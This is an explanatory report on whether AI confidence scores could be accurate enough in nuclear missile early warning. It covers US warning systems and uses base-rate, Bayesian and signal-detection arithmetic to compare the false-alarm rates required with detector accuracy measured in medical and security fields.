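# AI confidence scores in early warning of rare attacks: the accuracy required and the calibration measured

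## How missile early warning works and where AI enters it

Missile early warning systems detect a ballistic missile soon after launch, predict where it will land, and alert the people who must respond while they can still act. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, mainly to warn of nuclear attack, and the United States and Russia still run them. The American system is far better documented.

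Computers have helped to sort early-warning sensor data for decades. Machine learning, software that learns from past examples how to classify new ones, is newer, and the Pentagon now wants such software to attach confidence scores to its alerts. A confidence score is the probability a model assigns to its own output, such as a 92% chance that a moving hot spot is a missile. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the cases to which it assigns a 70% probability prove true. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

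### From launch to decision

The first evidence of a ballistic missile launch is heat from the engines, which burn for several minutes and produce a plume that infrared sensors in orbit can detect. The main American network, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has six primary satellites in geosynchronous orbit, matching the Earth's rotation, and several more sensors in elliptical orbits, according to Space Systems Command, which buys the US Space Force's equipment. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base, near Denver, watch the data around the clock. The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* describes a drill its reporters saw there in 2025, in which one operator shouts the country a missile has come from, the others repeat it, and the crew follows the track towards its likely point of impact.

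Ground-based radars supply a second kind of evidence. The satellites detect heat and the radars detect an object in flight, so sunlight that causes a false detection by the satellites should not cause one by the radars. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, reviewed a 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, the command responsible for nuclear forces. The rulebook was released with redactions and may since have been replaced. It listed early-warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Strategic Command calls having both kinds of evidence “dual phenomenology”.

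The rulebook divides the work into three jobs. Detection means picking a launch out of the background, which includes the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten the United States or its interests from those that do not, based on factors such as location and direction of flight. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Strategic Command says that, for all three, the balance between doing the job well and issuing anomalous reports can be adjusted, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

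The balance between speed and avoiding false reports depends on the use. For short-range missiles in a war zone, commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. For an attack on North America, the rulebook requires warning that is timely, accurate and unambiguous. Hayes doubts that unambiguous warning is realistic, because real-world information is normally degraded when it arrives.

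A Russian missile attack would leave little time to respond. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gives a minute-by-minute timeline of such an attack. It is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US launch policy. Satellites detect the plume one minute after launch. By minute four, warning teams at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, must report their confidence that a nuclear threat exists as no, medium or high. If it is medium or high, staff spend minutes four to nine notifying the president and calling whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president on the options in about a minute. Ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, the president gives an order at about minute 17,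 and the first warheads land from about minute 27.

In Blair's sequence, staff alert the president before any radar has detected a missile, so the first confidence report has to rely on infrared evidence and whatever the teams know about the political situation. People in the chain already give a confidence score of sorts, in a single word such as "medium". Outsiders can't tell what probability "medium" stands for or how often it would prove right.

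The haste comes from a policy of being able to launch before incoming warheads arrive. Successive administrations kept this policy despite decades of criticism from inside the government, much of it about accidental launches. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, documented this criticism.

### A launch is not an attack

One of the two questions the chain has to answer is whether something was launched. It comes up all the time, because states test missiles, put satellites into orbit and fight wars. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles for an uneventful shift at Buckley. *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force article (Ayre, 2026), reports that crews handled more than 150 within hours when Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, and nearly 200 that October. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* quotes General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command,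 on more than 11,000 launches tracked since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. These launches give crews both practice and feedback, since a real missile usually comes down somewhere, which settles whether the call was right.

Missile early warning has to establish whether a missile has been launched and whether the launch is part of a nuclear attack. No warning system has ever had a real nuclear attack to detect. An episode from March 1980 shows how different the two questions can be. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memorandum written the next day, told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that sensors had detected Soviet launches from the Kurile Islands, which was not unusual. However, the area that one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre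 convened an emergency conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Five minutes later the duty officers established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil. The sensors had detected the launches correctly from the start, and the officers spent the five minutes working out whether they were an attack.

A White House table of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, ranks the Threat Assessment Conference below the Missile Attack Conference. If NORAD judged its confidence medium or high during a Threat Assessment Conference, the call immediately became a Missile Attack Conference, which brought in the national security adviser and could bring in the president. Only six events led to a Threat Assessment Conference over a period from the late 1970s into the 1980s, according to figures Hayes takes from a 1985 thesis. A Senate inquiry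 of October 1980 found that no Missile Attack Conference had ever taken place, according to an opinion piece in Warrior Maven. A false warning still reached the White House in November 1979, when Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter with news of a Soviet attack and learned that there was none, according to the National Security Archive.

For the attack question, any period of watching ends in one of four ways.

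| | The system raises an alarm | The system stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **There is an attack** | Hit | Miss |
| **There is no attack** | False alarm | Correct silence |

No nuclear missile attack has ever occurred, and on nearly every day so far the warning system has correctly raised no alarm. This makes the system very hard to evaluate, because its record contains some information about false alarms but none about detected or missed attacks.

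### Where machine learning comes in

The best-documented use of machine learning in the American chain concerns the launch question. Sensors produce many tracks, which are moving objects that might be missiles, and most turn out to be something else. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force article, reported that personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and that about 1,200 false alarms occur for every real event. A false alarm in that article is an object that looks like a missile but is not one. This is much less serious than a false alarm in the table above, which is a false report of an attack.

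The two figures are also hard to reconcile with Hayes's, because dividing the first by the second gives about five real events a month, fewer than Hayes's figure for one quiet shift. Sodders defines neither count, so they are best read as a sign that false tracks vastly outnumber real ones.

The Space Force's remedy is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software that Northrop Grumman developed. It compares dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, with those of past tracks to separate real tracks from false ones. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80% without discarding a real event, Sodders reported. At 1,200 false tracks for every real one, that cut would still leave 240. The lack of discarded real events is weak evidence of reliability if few of the tracks were real, and Sodders does not give that number.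 Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, gives a lower reduction of 70%.

In January 2024 the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET reported that Northrop aimed to deliver the software in early 2025, and *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) gave 2025 as the start of operational use. Neither Northrop nor the Space Force appears to have announced either milestone. A different package has entered service. Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software for its warning satellites on 23 September 2025. The developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and a large gain in sensitivity but gives no error rates. Those rates matter because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, as John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET.

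Accounts of Northrop's software differ on what happens to a track it rejects. Sodders wrote of reducing the false events that operators see. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would mark a doubtful track but still show it, so that a person could decide. If the software wrongly rejected a real missile, operators would not see it under the first design but would see it marked as doubtful under the second.

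Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had asked companies for software to merge live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" for an analyst who handles each alert, a person who supervises and can step in, or an automated process. Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Bids were due on 24 September 2026.

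Peck does not mention nuclear warning or connect the project to the president's emergency conference. But the unit wants software that characterises events and attributes them to someone, as well as detecting them, which takes the project from the launch question towards the attack question. The requirements, as Peck reports them, include a numerical target for speed but only a "significant" improvement in accuracy over existing systems, and he mentions no standard for whether the confidence scores are right. An error in those scores could matter a great deal, while a few seconds either way would hardly matter in Blair's timeline, where three minutes pass between the first detection and the first confidence report.

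Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, likewise argues that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that a model may lack. She also thinks AI could help in other ways, for example by comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles or by spotting a faulty sensor.

Such comparisons depend on the past resembling the present. Stengel said that when countries change their weapons, developers have to add the new ones to the training material. The sensors change too. The Space Force retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era warning constellation in September 2026 and is about to field a new generation (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Northrop's software learned from the SBIRS archive, which contains one set of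 sensors' observations of the missiles of its day and, like every other archive, no record of a nuclear missile attack.

### Human control and what is public

Official policy keeps people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined the pledge with Britain and France or the 2024 statement.

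The three Western governments included actions that *inform* a decision, which plausibly covers the assessment of a warning, while the American-Chinese statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Even under the broader promise, a model could shape what the human sees. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is not enough, because it is unclear what control means when leaders depend on AI-produced assessments or have too little time to do without them.

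The evidence needed to settle how far anyone should depend on AI confidence scores is not public. No military has published error rates or calibration data for a warning classifier in operational use. The Space Force's figures on false tracks come from a trial and cover launches. Strategic Command has ten measures of how well its theatre warning performs, but it redacted them from the rulebook it released, and Hayes found no current public count of how many events crews detect and dismiss each day. Any estimate of how a warning model's confidence scores would behave therefore has to rely on statistics and on calibration measured in AI models from other fields. How good would such a score have to be before anyone could use it to help judge whether a very rare attack is under way, and how good are the scores that AI models give now?

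## Base rates: why most alarms about a rare attack are false

How good a warning score has to be depends above all on how rare the attack is. Doctors face the same problem when they screen large numbers of people for a disease that few of them have.

England's breast screening programme examined 2.15 million women in 2024–25 and found 19,291 cancers, about 9 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). The release does not give the number of women recalled for further tests, but 35 in every 1,000 is a plausible rate for this programme. At that rate, 9 of the 35 women recalled would have cancer and 26 would not, so about three-quarters of the recalls would be false alarms.

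Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value, and it depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of all screened women who have cancer, here a little over 9 in 1,000, including the cancers that mammograms miss. The hit rate is the share of cancers that lead to a recall. The false-positive rate is the share of women without cancer who are recalled, which is 26 out of roughly 990, or 2.6%. That error rate is low, but there are about 110 women without cancer for every woman with it, so most recalls are false alarms.

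### The same test for a rarer disease

For a given test, the rarer the disease, the larger the share of positive results that are false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a test that detects 99% of people with a disease and clears 99% of people without it, where the disease affects one person in 10,000. Of a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. If the disease affected one person in 1,000, the chance would be about 9%. Ignoring how common the disease is, known as its base rate, when interpreting a positive result is called the base-rate fallacy.

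Welsh police had this problem at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where they used face-recognition software to scan about 170,000 fans for people of interest. The software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of the matches were wrong, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. Just 7% of its alarms were right, even though it wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd.

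Overall accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) notes that if 1% of cases are positive, a model that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time and detects nothing. Similarly, a nuclear warning system that never raised an alarm would have had perfect accuracy so far, because there has been no nuclear attack for it to miss.

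Bulgakov and Turchin also give the general formula:

positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

As the base rate approaches zero, so does the positive predictive value, unless the false-positive rate shrinks along with it.

### Prior odds and the strength of evidence

The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The theorem is easier to use with odds, and a CIA article on prediction writes it as R = P × L. P is the prior odds, before the evidence arrives, and R is the revised odds. L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For an alarm, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate.

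In Axelsson's disease example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. Multiplying them gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is a probability of about 1%. A likelihood ratio of 99 is strong evidence by most standards, enough to raise a 50% suspicion to 99% confidence, but it isn't strong enough to overcome prior odds of 1 to 9,999.

Axelsson studied software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. Like missile warning, it runs continuously and finds nothing most of the time. He imagined a small network with a few dozen users. Each day it produces a million log entries and has two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten entries, so break-ins account for 2 in every 100,000 entries. If the software detects all of those entries, about two-thirds of its alarms are real when it also flags one innocent entry in 100,000, but only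 about 2% are real when it flags one in 1,000.

The hit rate matters much less than the false-positive rate. With the lower of those false-positive rates, cutting the hit rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than to recognise intrusions. In the published tests he examined, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than required. A few came close to the required rate, including one in a Pentagon-funded trial that used simulated network traffic.

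### The reference case

Axelsson could assume two attacks a day, but a calculation for nuclear attack has to assume a far lower rate. The reference case here is a system that faces one attack per 1,000 years, detects 99% of attacks, and decides once a day whether to raise an alarm (a decision period of one day). These figures are assumptions for calculation, not a forecast. They give a base rate of one attack in about 365,000 days, or 2.7 in a million per day.

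Over 100,000 years, the system would face 100 attacks and raise an alarm for 99 of them. For half of its alarms to be real, it could raise only 99 false ones, or about one every 1,000 years. For 90% to be real, it could raise only 11 false ones, or about one every 9,000 years, and for 99%, only one.

| Daily false-positive rate | Average time between false alarms | False alarms in 100,000 years | Share of alarms that are real |
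|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 days | 365,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 years | 3,650 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 370,000 | 1,000 years | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 3.3 million | 9,000 years | 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 37 million | 100,000 years | 1 | 99% |

A system that raises no alarm on 99.99% of attack-free days would still raise a false alarm about every 27 years, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

The prior odds of an attack are about 1 to 365,000, so an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 365,000 to make an attack as likely as not, and about 36 million to make it 99% probable. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, only a tiny false-positive rate can produce ratios that large. Raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% would add only one real alarm in 100,000 years. Even a system that missed half of all attacks would need only about half the false-positive rate of one that caught them all to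 keep half of its alarms real.

An alarm that is probably false is still useful. At one false alarm every 27 years, an alarm raises the probability of attack almost ten thousand times, from 2.7 in a million to 2.6%. That is ample reason to look at other evidence, though most people would surely want more evidence before launching nuclear weapons. When a detector gives no alarm, there is almost always no attack, however poor the detector is, as Axelsson noted. Which row of the table a military should aim for depends on how it weighs the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm.

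### One in a million of what?

A classifier with a false-positive rate of one in a million could be excellent or hopeless in the reference case, depending on what it classifies and how often. The table below gives four possibilities. The figure for tracks uses the 6,500 potential missile events a month that Sodders reported for American crews, and the figure for sensor frames assumes one image every ten seconds.

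| One false alarm per million | Decisions per year | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1 | 1 million years | 99.9% |
| Days | 365 | 2,700 years | 73% |
| Tracks | 78,000 | 13 years | 1.3% |
| Sensor frames | 3.2 million | 4 months | 0.03% |

A false-positive rate or likelihood ratio is meaningless unless we know how often the system decides. To reach even odds in the reference case, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 if the system decides once a year, 365,000 if it decides once a day, and 3.2 billion if it decides once per frame. All three ratios amount to the same requirement of one false alarm in about 1,000 years. It is clearer to state the expected time between false alarms and compare it with the expected time between attacks.

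Multiplying the error rate per frame by the number of frames in a year does not always give the number of false alarms per year. Sunlight reflected from a cloud might fool a sensor for many frames in a row, and a crew would probably count that as one false alarm. Axelsson used the term "unit of analysis problem" for the related difficulty of deciding how much data a detector must examine before it can be said to have missed an attack. He avoided the problem by treating every ten log entries as one event. A developer who reports error rates per frame or per track would have to explain how the system groups frames or tracks into alarms.

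### How rare is a nuclear attack?

The base rate is the least reliable number in the reference case because there are no past attacks from which to calculate it. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies Bayes' theorem to American warning signals, treats such probabilities as degrees of belief and cautions that they may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for them.

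The absence of attacks so far narrows the range only a little. No nuclear attack has occurred in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. If the true risk were 1 in 100 per year, the chance of such a long quiet period would be 46%. At 1 in 1,000 it would be 93%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 99%. The quiet period is therefore only about twice as likely at the lowest of these rates as at the highest.

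*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a standard method for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. The method starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then updates on the occasions when the event could have occurred but didn't. For 77 years without an attack, it would give an average risk of about 1 in 79 per year. That result depends heavily on the starting assumption, which gives a 90% annual risk of attack as much initial weight as a 0.1% risk.

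Forecasts also provide estimates of the base rate. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or about one catastrophe in 400 years and one in 2,000 years if the risk is spread evenly over the 21 years. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%. Williams and colleagues also converted the results of earlier surveys, some of which asked about smaller attacks, to annual rates, which ranged from about 0.05% to 2.2%.

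These figures can't be used directly as the base rate for one country's warning system. The survey counted a war between India and Pakistan, for example, which would not be an attack on the United States. It also left out attacks that killed fewer than 10 million people, which an American system would need to detect.

An attack does not have to be deliberate. If Russia launched missiles because of a false alarm in its own system, the United States would face a real attack. Barrett and colleagues estimated a median probability of 0.9% a year that either country would launch in response to a false alarm. If that risk were split equally, each country would face a mistaken attack about once in 220 years. Their 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7% a year, and they advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

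A rate of one attack in 1,000 years falls within the range of these estimates, but so do much higher rates, and a lower rate is easy to defend. The next table shows the results for rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

| | One attack in 100 years | One attack in 1,000 years | One attack in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are real, at one false alarm per 27 years | 21% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
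| Time between false alarms for 50% to be real | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Time between false alarms for 90% to be real | 900 years | 9,000 years | 90,000 years |
| Likelihood ratio for even odds, per day | 36,500 | 365,000 | 3.65 million |

Even at one attack per century, which is more pessimistic than either median in the 2024 survey, about four out of five alarms would be false in a system with one false alarm every 27 years. Most alarms would therefore be false despite the uncertainty about the attack rate. The exact accuracy required remains uncertain because it changes in proportion to that rate, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

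### Alarms during a crisis

A more serious objection is that the base rate changes from day to day. Doctors usually order a test because a patient has symptoms, and the disease is far more common among people with those symptoms than in the general population, as Scientific American explains. Similarly, an attack could be more likely when international tension is high. Blum and Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who keeps revising the probability of attack as signals arrive and must choose between alerting a leader and waiting to learn more.

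Suppose the chance of an attack during a crisis is 1% per day, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. If a system has a hit rate of 99% and a daily false-positive rate of 1%, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99, which makes the odds of a real attack exactly even. In the reference case, only about one in 3,700 alarms from the same system would be real.

A risk of 1% a day is very high, implying a 12% chance of attack over 13 days and 26% over 30. The risk during ordinary tension is far lower. After Russia invaded Ukraine, forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the probability of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, or about 1 in 100,000 per day.

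The objection holds at lower levels of risk too. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely annual probability of a US-Russian crisis at 2% and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days, basing these figures largely on the Cuban Missile Crisis. At that rate there would be 20 crises in 1,000 years. If the reference case's one attack always came during a crisis, the risk of attack on a crisis day would be about 0.24%. For a system with one false alarm every 27 years, about 96% of alarms during crises would then be real, but fewer than 3% of alarms overall would be, because every alarm in a calm period would be false.

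This is a good reason not to apply the reference case to every alarm. Relaxing the requirement because of it would still be risky, because crews who learned to dismiss alarms in calm periods would have no defence against a surprise attack. In a crisis, armed forces also move, exercise and sometimes fire missiles, which gives a classifier more objects to classify, some of them unfamiliar. Its daily false-positive rate could then rise even if it made no more errors per object. With a 1% daily risk of attack in the crisis, a rise in that rate from 1% to 10% would reduce the share of alarms that are real from 50% to 9%. If the false-positive rate rose by the same factor as the odds of attack, an alarm in a crisis would be no more likely to be real than one in calm times.

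The rules for interpreting evidence may also change. Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries require signals from satellites and radar in calm periods but might accept either one in a crisis. The *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD once worked. NORAD gave strategic intelligence, such as signs of rising tension, the same weight as satellites or radar, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. Tension and one false alarm could therefore have produced high confidence. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might cause an unexplained sensor failure, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an outage as a sign of attack.

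An estimate based on Bayes' theorem should take tension into account, but treating tension as equal to a sensor can badly overstate the probability of attack. If the risk of attack is 0.24% a day and one sensor with a 1% daily false-positive rate raises an alarm, the probability of attack is about 19%, which few people would call high confidence.

If software merges sensor data with intelligence reports, as the Defense Innovation Unit has requested, its confidence score might already reflect the political situation. A commander who then raised the score because of the crisis would count the same evidence twice. In this example, that would inflate the odds of attack by a factor of almost 900.

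## Signal detection: how well attack and non-attack must be separated

Any warning system can reach a very low false-positive rate if its alarm threshold is set high enough, but it will then miss more attacks. It can combine that rate with a 99% hit rate only if its scores separate attacks from everything else well enough. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate the separation required.

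The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea for signal detection theory from Second World War radar experts, who had to pick out a few meaningful signals from random noise, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Acoustics Today (2021) places the main work at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there about ideal detectors, and Swets and a graduate student, David Green, helped turn them into a general theory of how people detect faint sights and sounds. Green and Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard text.

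### Overlapping scores

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain signal detection theory using glaucoma, a disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A pressure between 10 and 40 could come from either group, so no rule based on pressure alone can classify every eye correctly. The doctor must choose a threshold, say 30, and classify every eye at or above it as diseased. A lower threshold would catch more glaucoma but flag more healthy eyes.

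A warning system that scores each day's evidence has the same problem. Attack-free days produce one distribution of scores, attacks would produce another, and the system raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, moving from a strict threshold to a lenient one raises the share of cancers found from 80% to 95%, but also raises the share of women without cancer who are flagged from 20% to 50%. A hit rate quoted alone therefore means little, because lowering the threshold raises it. Swets and colleagues reported that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without specifying a false-positive rate, and that manufacturers accepted this.

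Two numbers describe how well a detector separates the groups, whatever its threshold. One is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of attack and non-attack, in standard deviations. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people taking a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, and the other scores 98% and 50%. The first person gets more answers right overall, but both have a d′ of about 2. The other person just says "yes" more readily.

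The other measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-attack. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under the normal model, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92, which is roughly how well height separates men from women.

### One score, several thresholds

The best threshold depends on how likely an attack is and how much each kind of error costs. After seeing a score, it is worth raising an alarm if

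probability of attack × cost of a miss > probability of no attack × cost of a false alarm

Each cost is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one. Dividing both sides by the probability of no attack and by the cost of a miss shows that the odds of attack must exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the condition becomes

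likelihood ratio > odds against attack × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this rule in 1954. Its likelihood ratio is calculated for a single score, rather than for alarms in general, by dividing the height of the attack distribution at that score by the height of the non-attack distribution. In the glaucoma example, the ratio is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one-half at 20.

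Rarity alone can greatly raise the best threshold. Swets and colleagues studied blood tests for HIV, which infected an estimated 30 in 100,000 low-risk blood donors and 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. If errors did the same harm in both groups, the best threshold would be a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors. The manufacturers used the same threshold for everyone. In the reference case, the odds against an attack are 365,000 to 1, so the threshold starts at a likelihood ratio of 365,000.

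The cost ratio depends on what the alarm sets off. Waking an officer unnecessarily does very little harm, dispersing bombers to other airfields does more and could alarm the other side, and launching missiles by mistake would be catastrophic. The table below applies the rule to a detector with an AUC of 0.99 (a d′ of 3.3) and an attack rate of one per 1,000 years. The costs are made up for illustration.

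| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio required | Probability of attack that justifies it | Time between false alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake an officer | 100,000 times | 3.65 | 0.001% | 48 days | 89% |
| Disperse bombers | 1,000 times | 365 | 0.1% | 9 years | 44% |
| Launch missiles | Equal | 365,000 | 50% | 180,000 years | 1% |

The same detector is good enough for deciding whether to wake an officer but almost useless for deciding whether to launch. Treating a mistaken launch and a missed attack as equally bad also sets a low bar for launching, because a country that held back during a real attack could still retaliate with submarines. If a mistaken launch were ten times worse than a miss, the probability of attack would have to reach 91% to justify launching. A response that did a millionth as much harm as a miss would be worthwhile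 every day without any evidence of an attack, which is roughly the argument for keeping crews on duty around the clock.

Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds at once when several actions are possible. The American system of conferences already does something similar, since a Threat Assessment Conference requires less confidence than a Missile Attack Conference. This is a good argument for software that reports a probability instead of a simple alarm, because people at each level could then apply their own threshold, provided the probability is right.

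### The separation the reference case needs

A system in the reference case needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 370,000 per day for half of its alarms to be real. On the normal model, that puts the threshold 4.55 standard deviations above the average non-attack score. To catch 99% of attacks, the average attack score must be another 2.33 standard deviations above the threshold. The two averages must therefore be about 6.9 standard deviations apart (d′ ≈ 6.9). For two groups of people whose heights vary as much as men's do, that would be a difference of nearly half a metre in average height.

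Stricter targets require only a little more separation. For 90% of alarms to be real, d′ would have to be 7.3, and for 99% it would have to be 7.8. The normal curve falls so steeply that moving the threshold by less than one standard deviation cuts false alarms a hundredfold.

Even with a d′ of 6.9, some alarms would be much stronger evidence of an attack than others. Half of all alarms would be real, but a score just above the threshold would have a likelihood ratio of about 2,000, which implies a 0.6% chance of attack. A commander who knew only that the alarm had sounded could not tell whether an attack was this unlikely or nearly certain.

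Published detectors are far below this level. In one of the mammography experiments that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists had an AUC of 0.81 without help. In a Singapore comparison, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, consultant radiologists reached 0.90 and an AI system working alone reached 0.93, a difference that could be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the published studies and gives about 0.89 for AI alone, with a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* that the best of 11 AI systems reached 0.92 in a contest to find early cancer in images of the gullet.

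Swets and colleagues cite a better detector, a machine that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for finding plastic explosives in airport luggage. Its hit rate of 95% and false-positive rate of 5% give a d′ of 3.3 and an AUC of 0.99.

The next table converts these AUCs to d′ using the normal model. The last column shows the share of attacks each detector would catch if it made one decision a day and met the reference case's limit of one false alarm per 1,000 years.

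| Detector | AUC | d′ | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| General radiologists, mammograms | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.05% |
| AI, mammograms (pooled) | 0.89 | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| Consultant radiologists, mammograms | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| Best AI in the gullet cancer contest | 0.92 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| AI, mammograms (Singapore) | 0.93 | 2.1 | 0.7% |
| Better HIV blood tests | 0.97 | 2.7 | 3% |
| Explosives detector | 0.99 | 3.3 | 10% |
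| Reference case | 0.9999994 | 6.9 | 99% |

The table shows only how far the requirement exceeds what counts as good performance in other fields. None of the detectors listed was built for missile warning, and tumours may be harder to recognise than missiles.

### Why a good AUC misleads

The explosives detector has an AUC of 0.99, but its average score for a real bomb is only 3.3 standard deviations above its average for harmless luggage. At the reference case's threshold, 4.55 standard deviations above the harmless average, it would catch only about 10% of attacks. Lowering the threshold until it caught 99% would raise its false-positive rate to 17%, or one false alarm every six days. In airports, where bombs are extremely rare, there were an estimated 5 million false alarms for every real one.

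AUC is a poor guide here because it covers every possible threshold, including those nobody could use. The reference case allows a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 370,000, so only that fraction of the ROC graph's width is usable, and a detector's performance there has almost no effect on its AUC.

AUC also does not depend on the base rate. The gullet contest's full test set had about seven harmless images for every cancer, and 32% of the best system's alarms were correct when it was set to find 90% of cancers. When Jaspers and colleagues resampled the images to a more realistic ratio of 100 to 1, only 3.5% were correct. They warn that such differences may not show up in AUC and recommend reporting the share of correct alarms at the hit rate doctors require.

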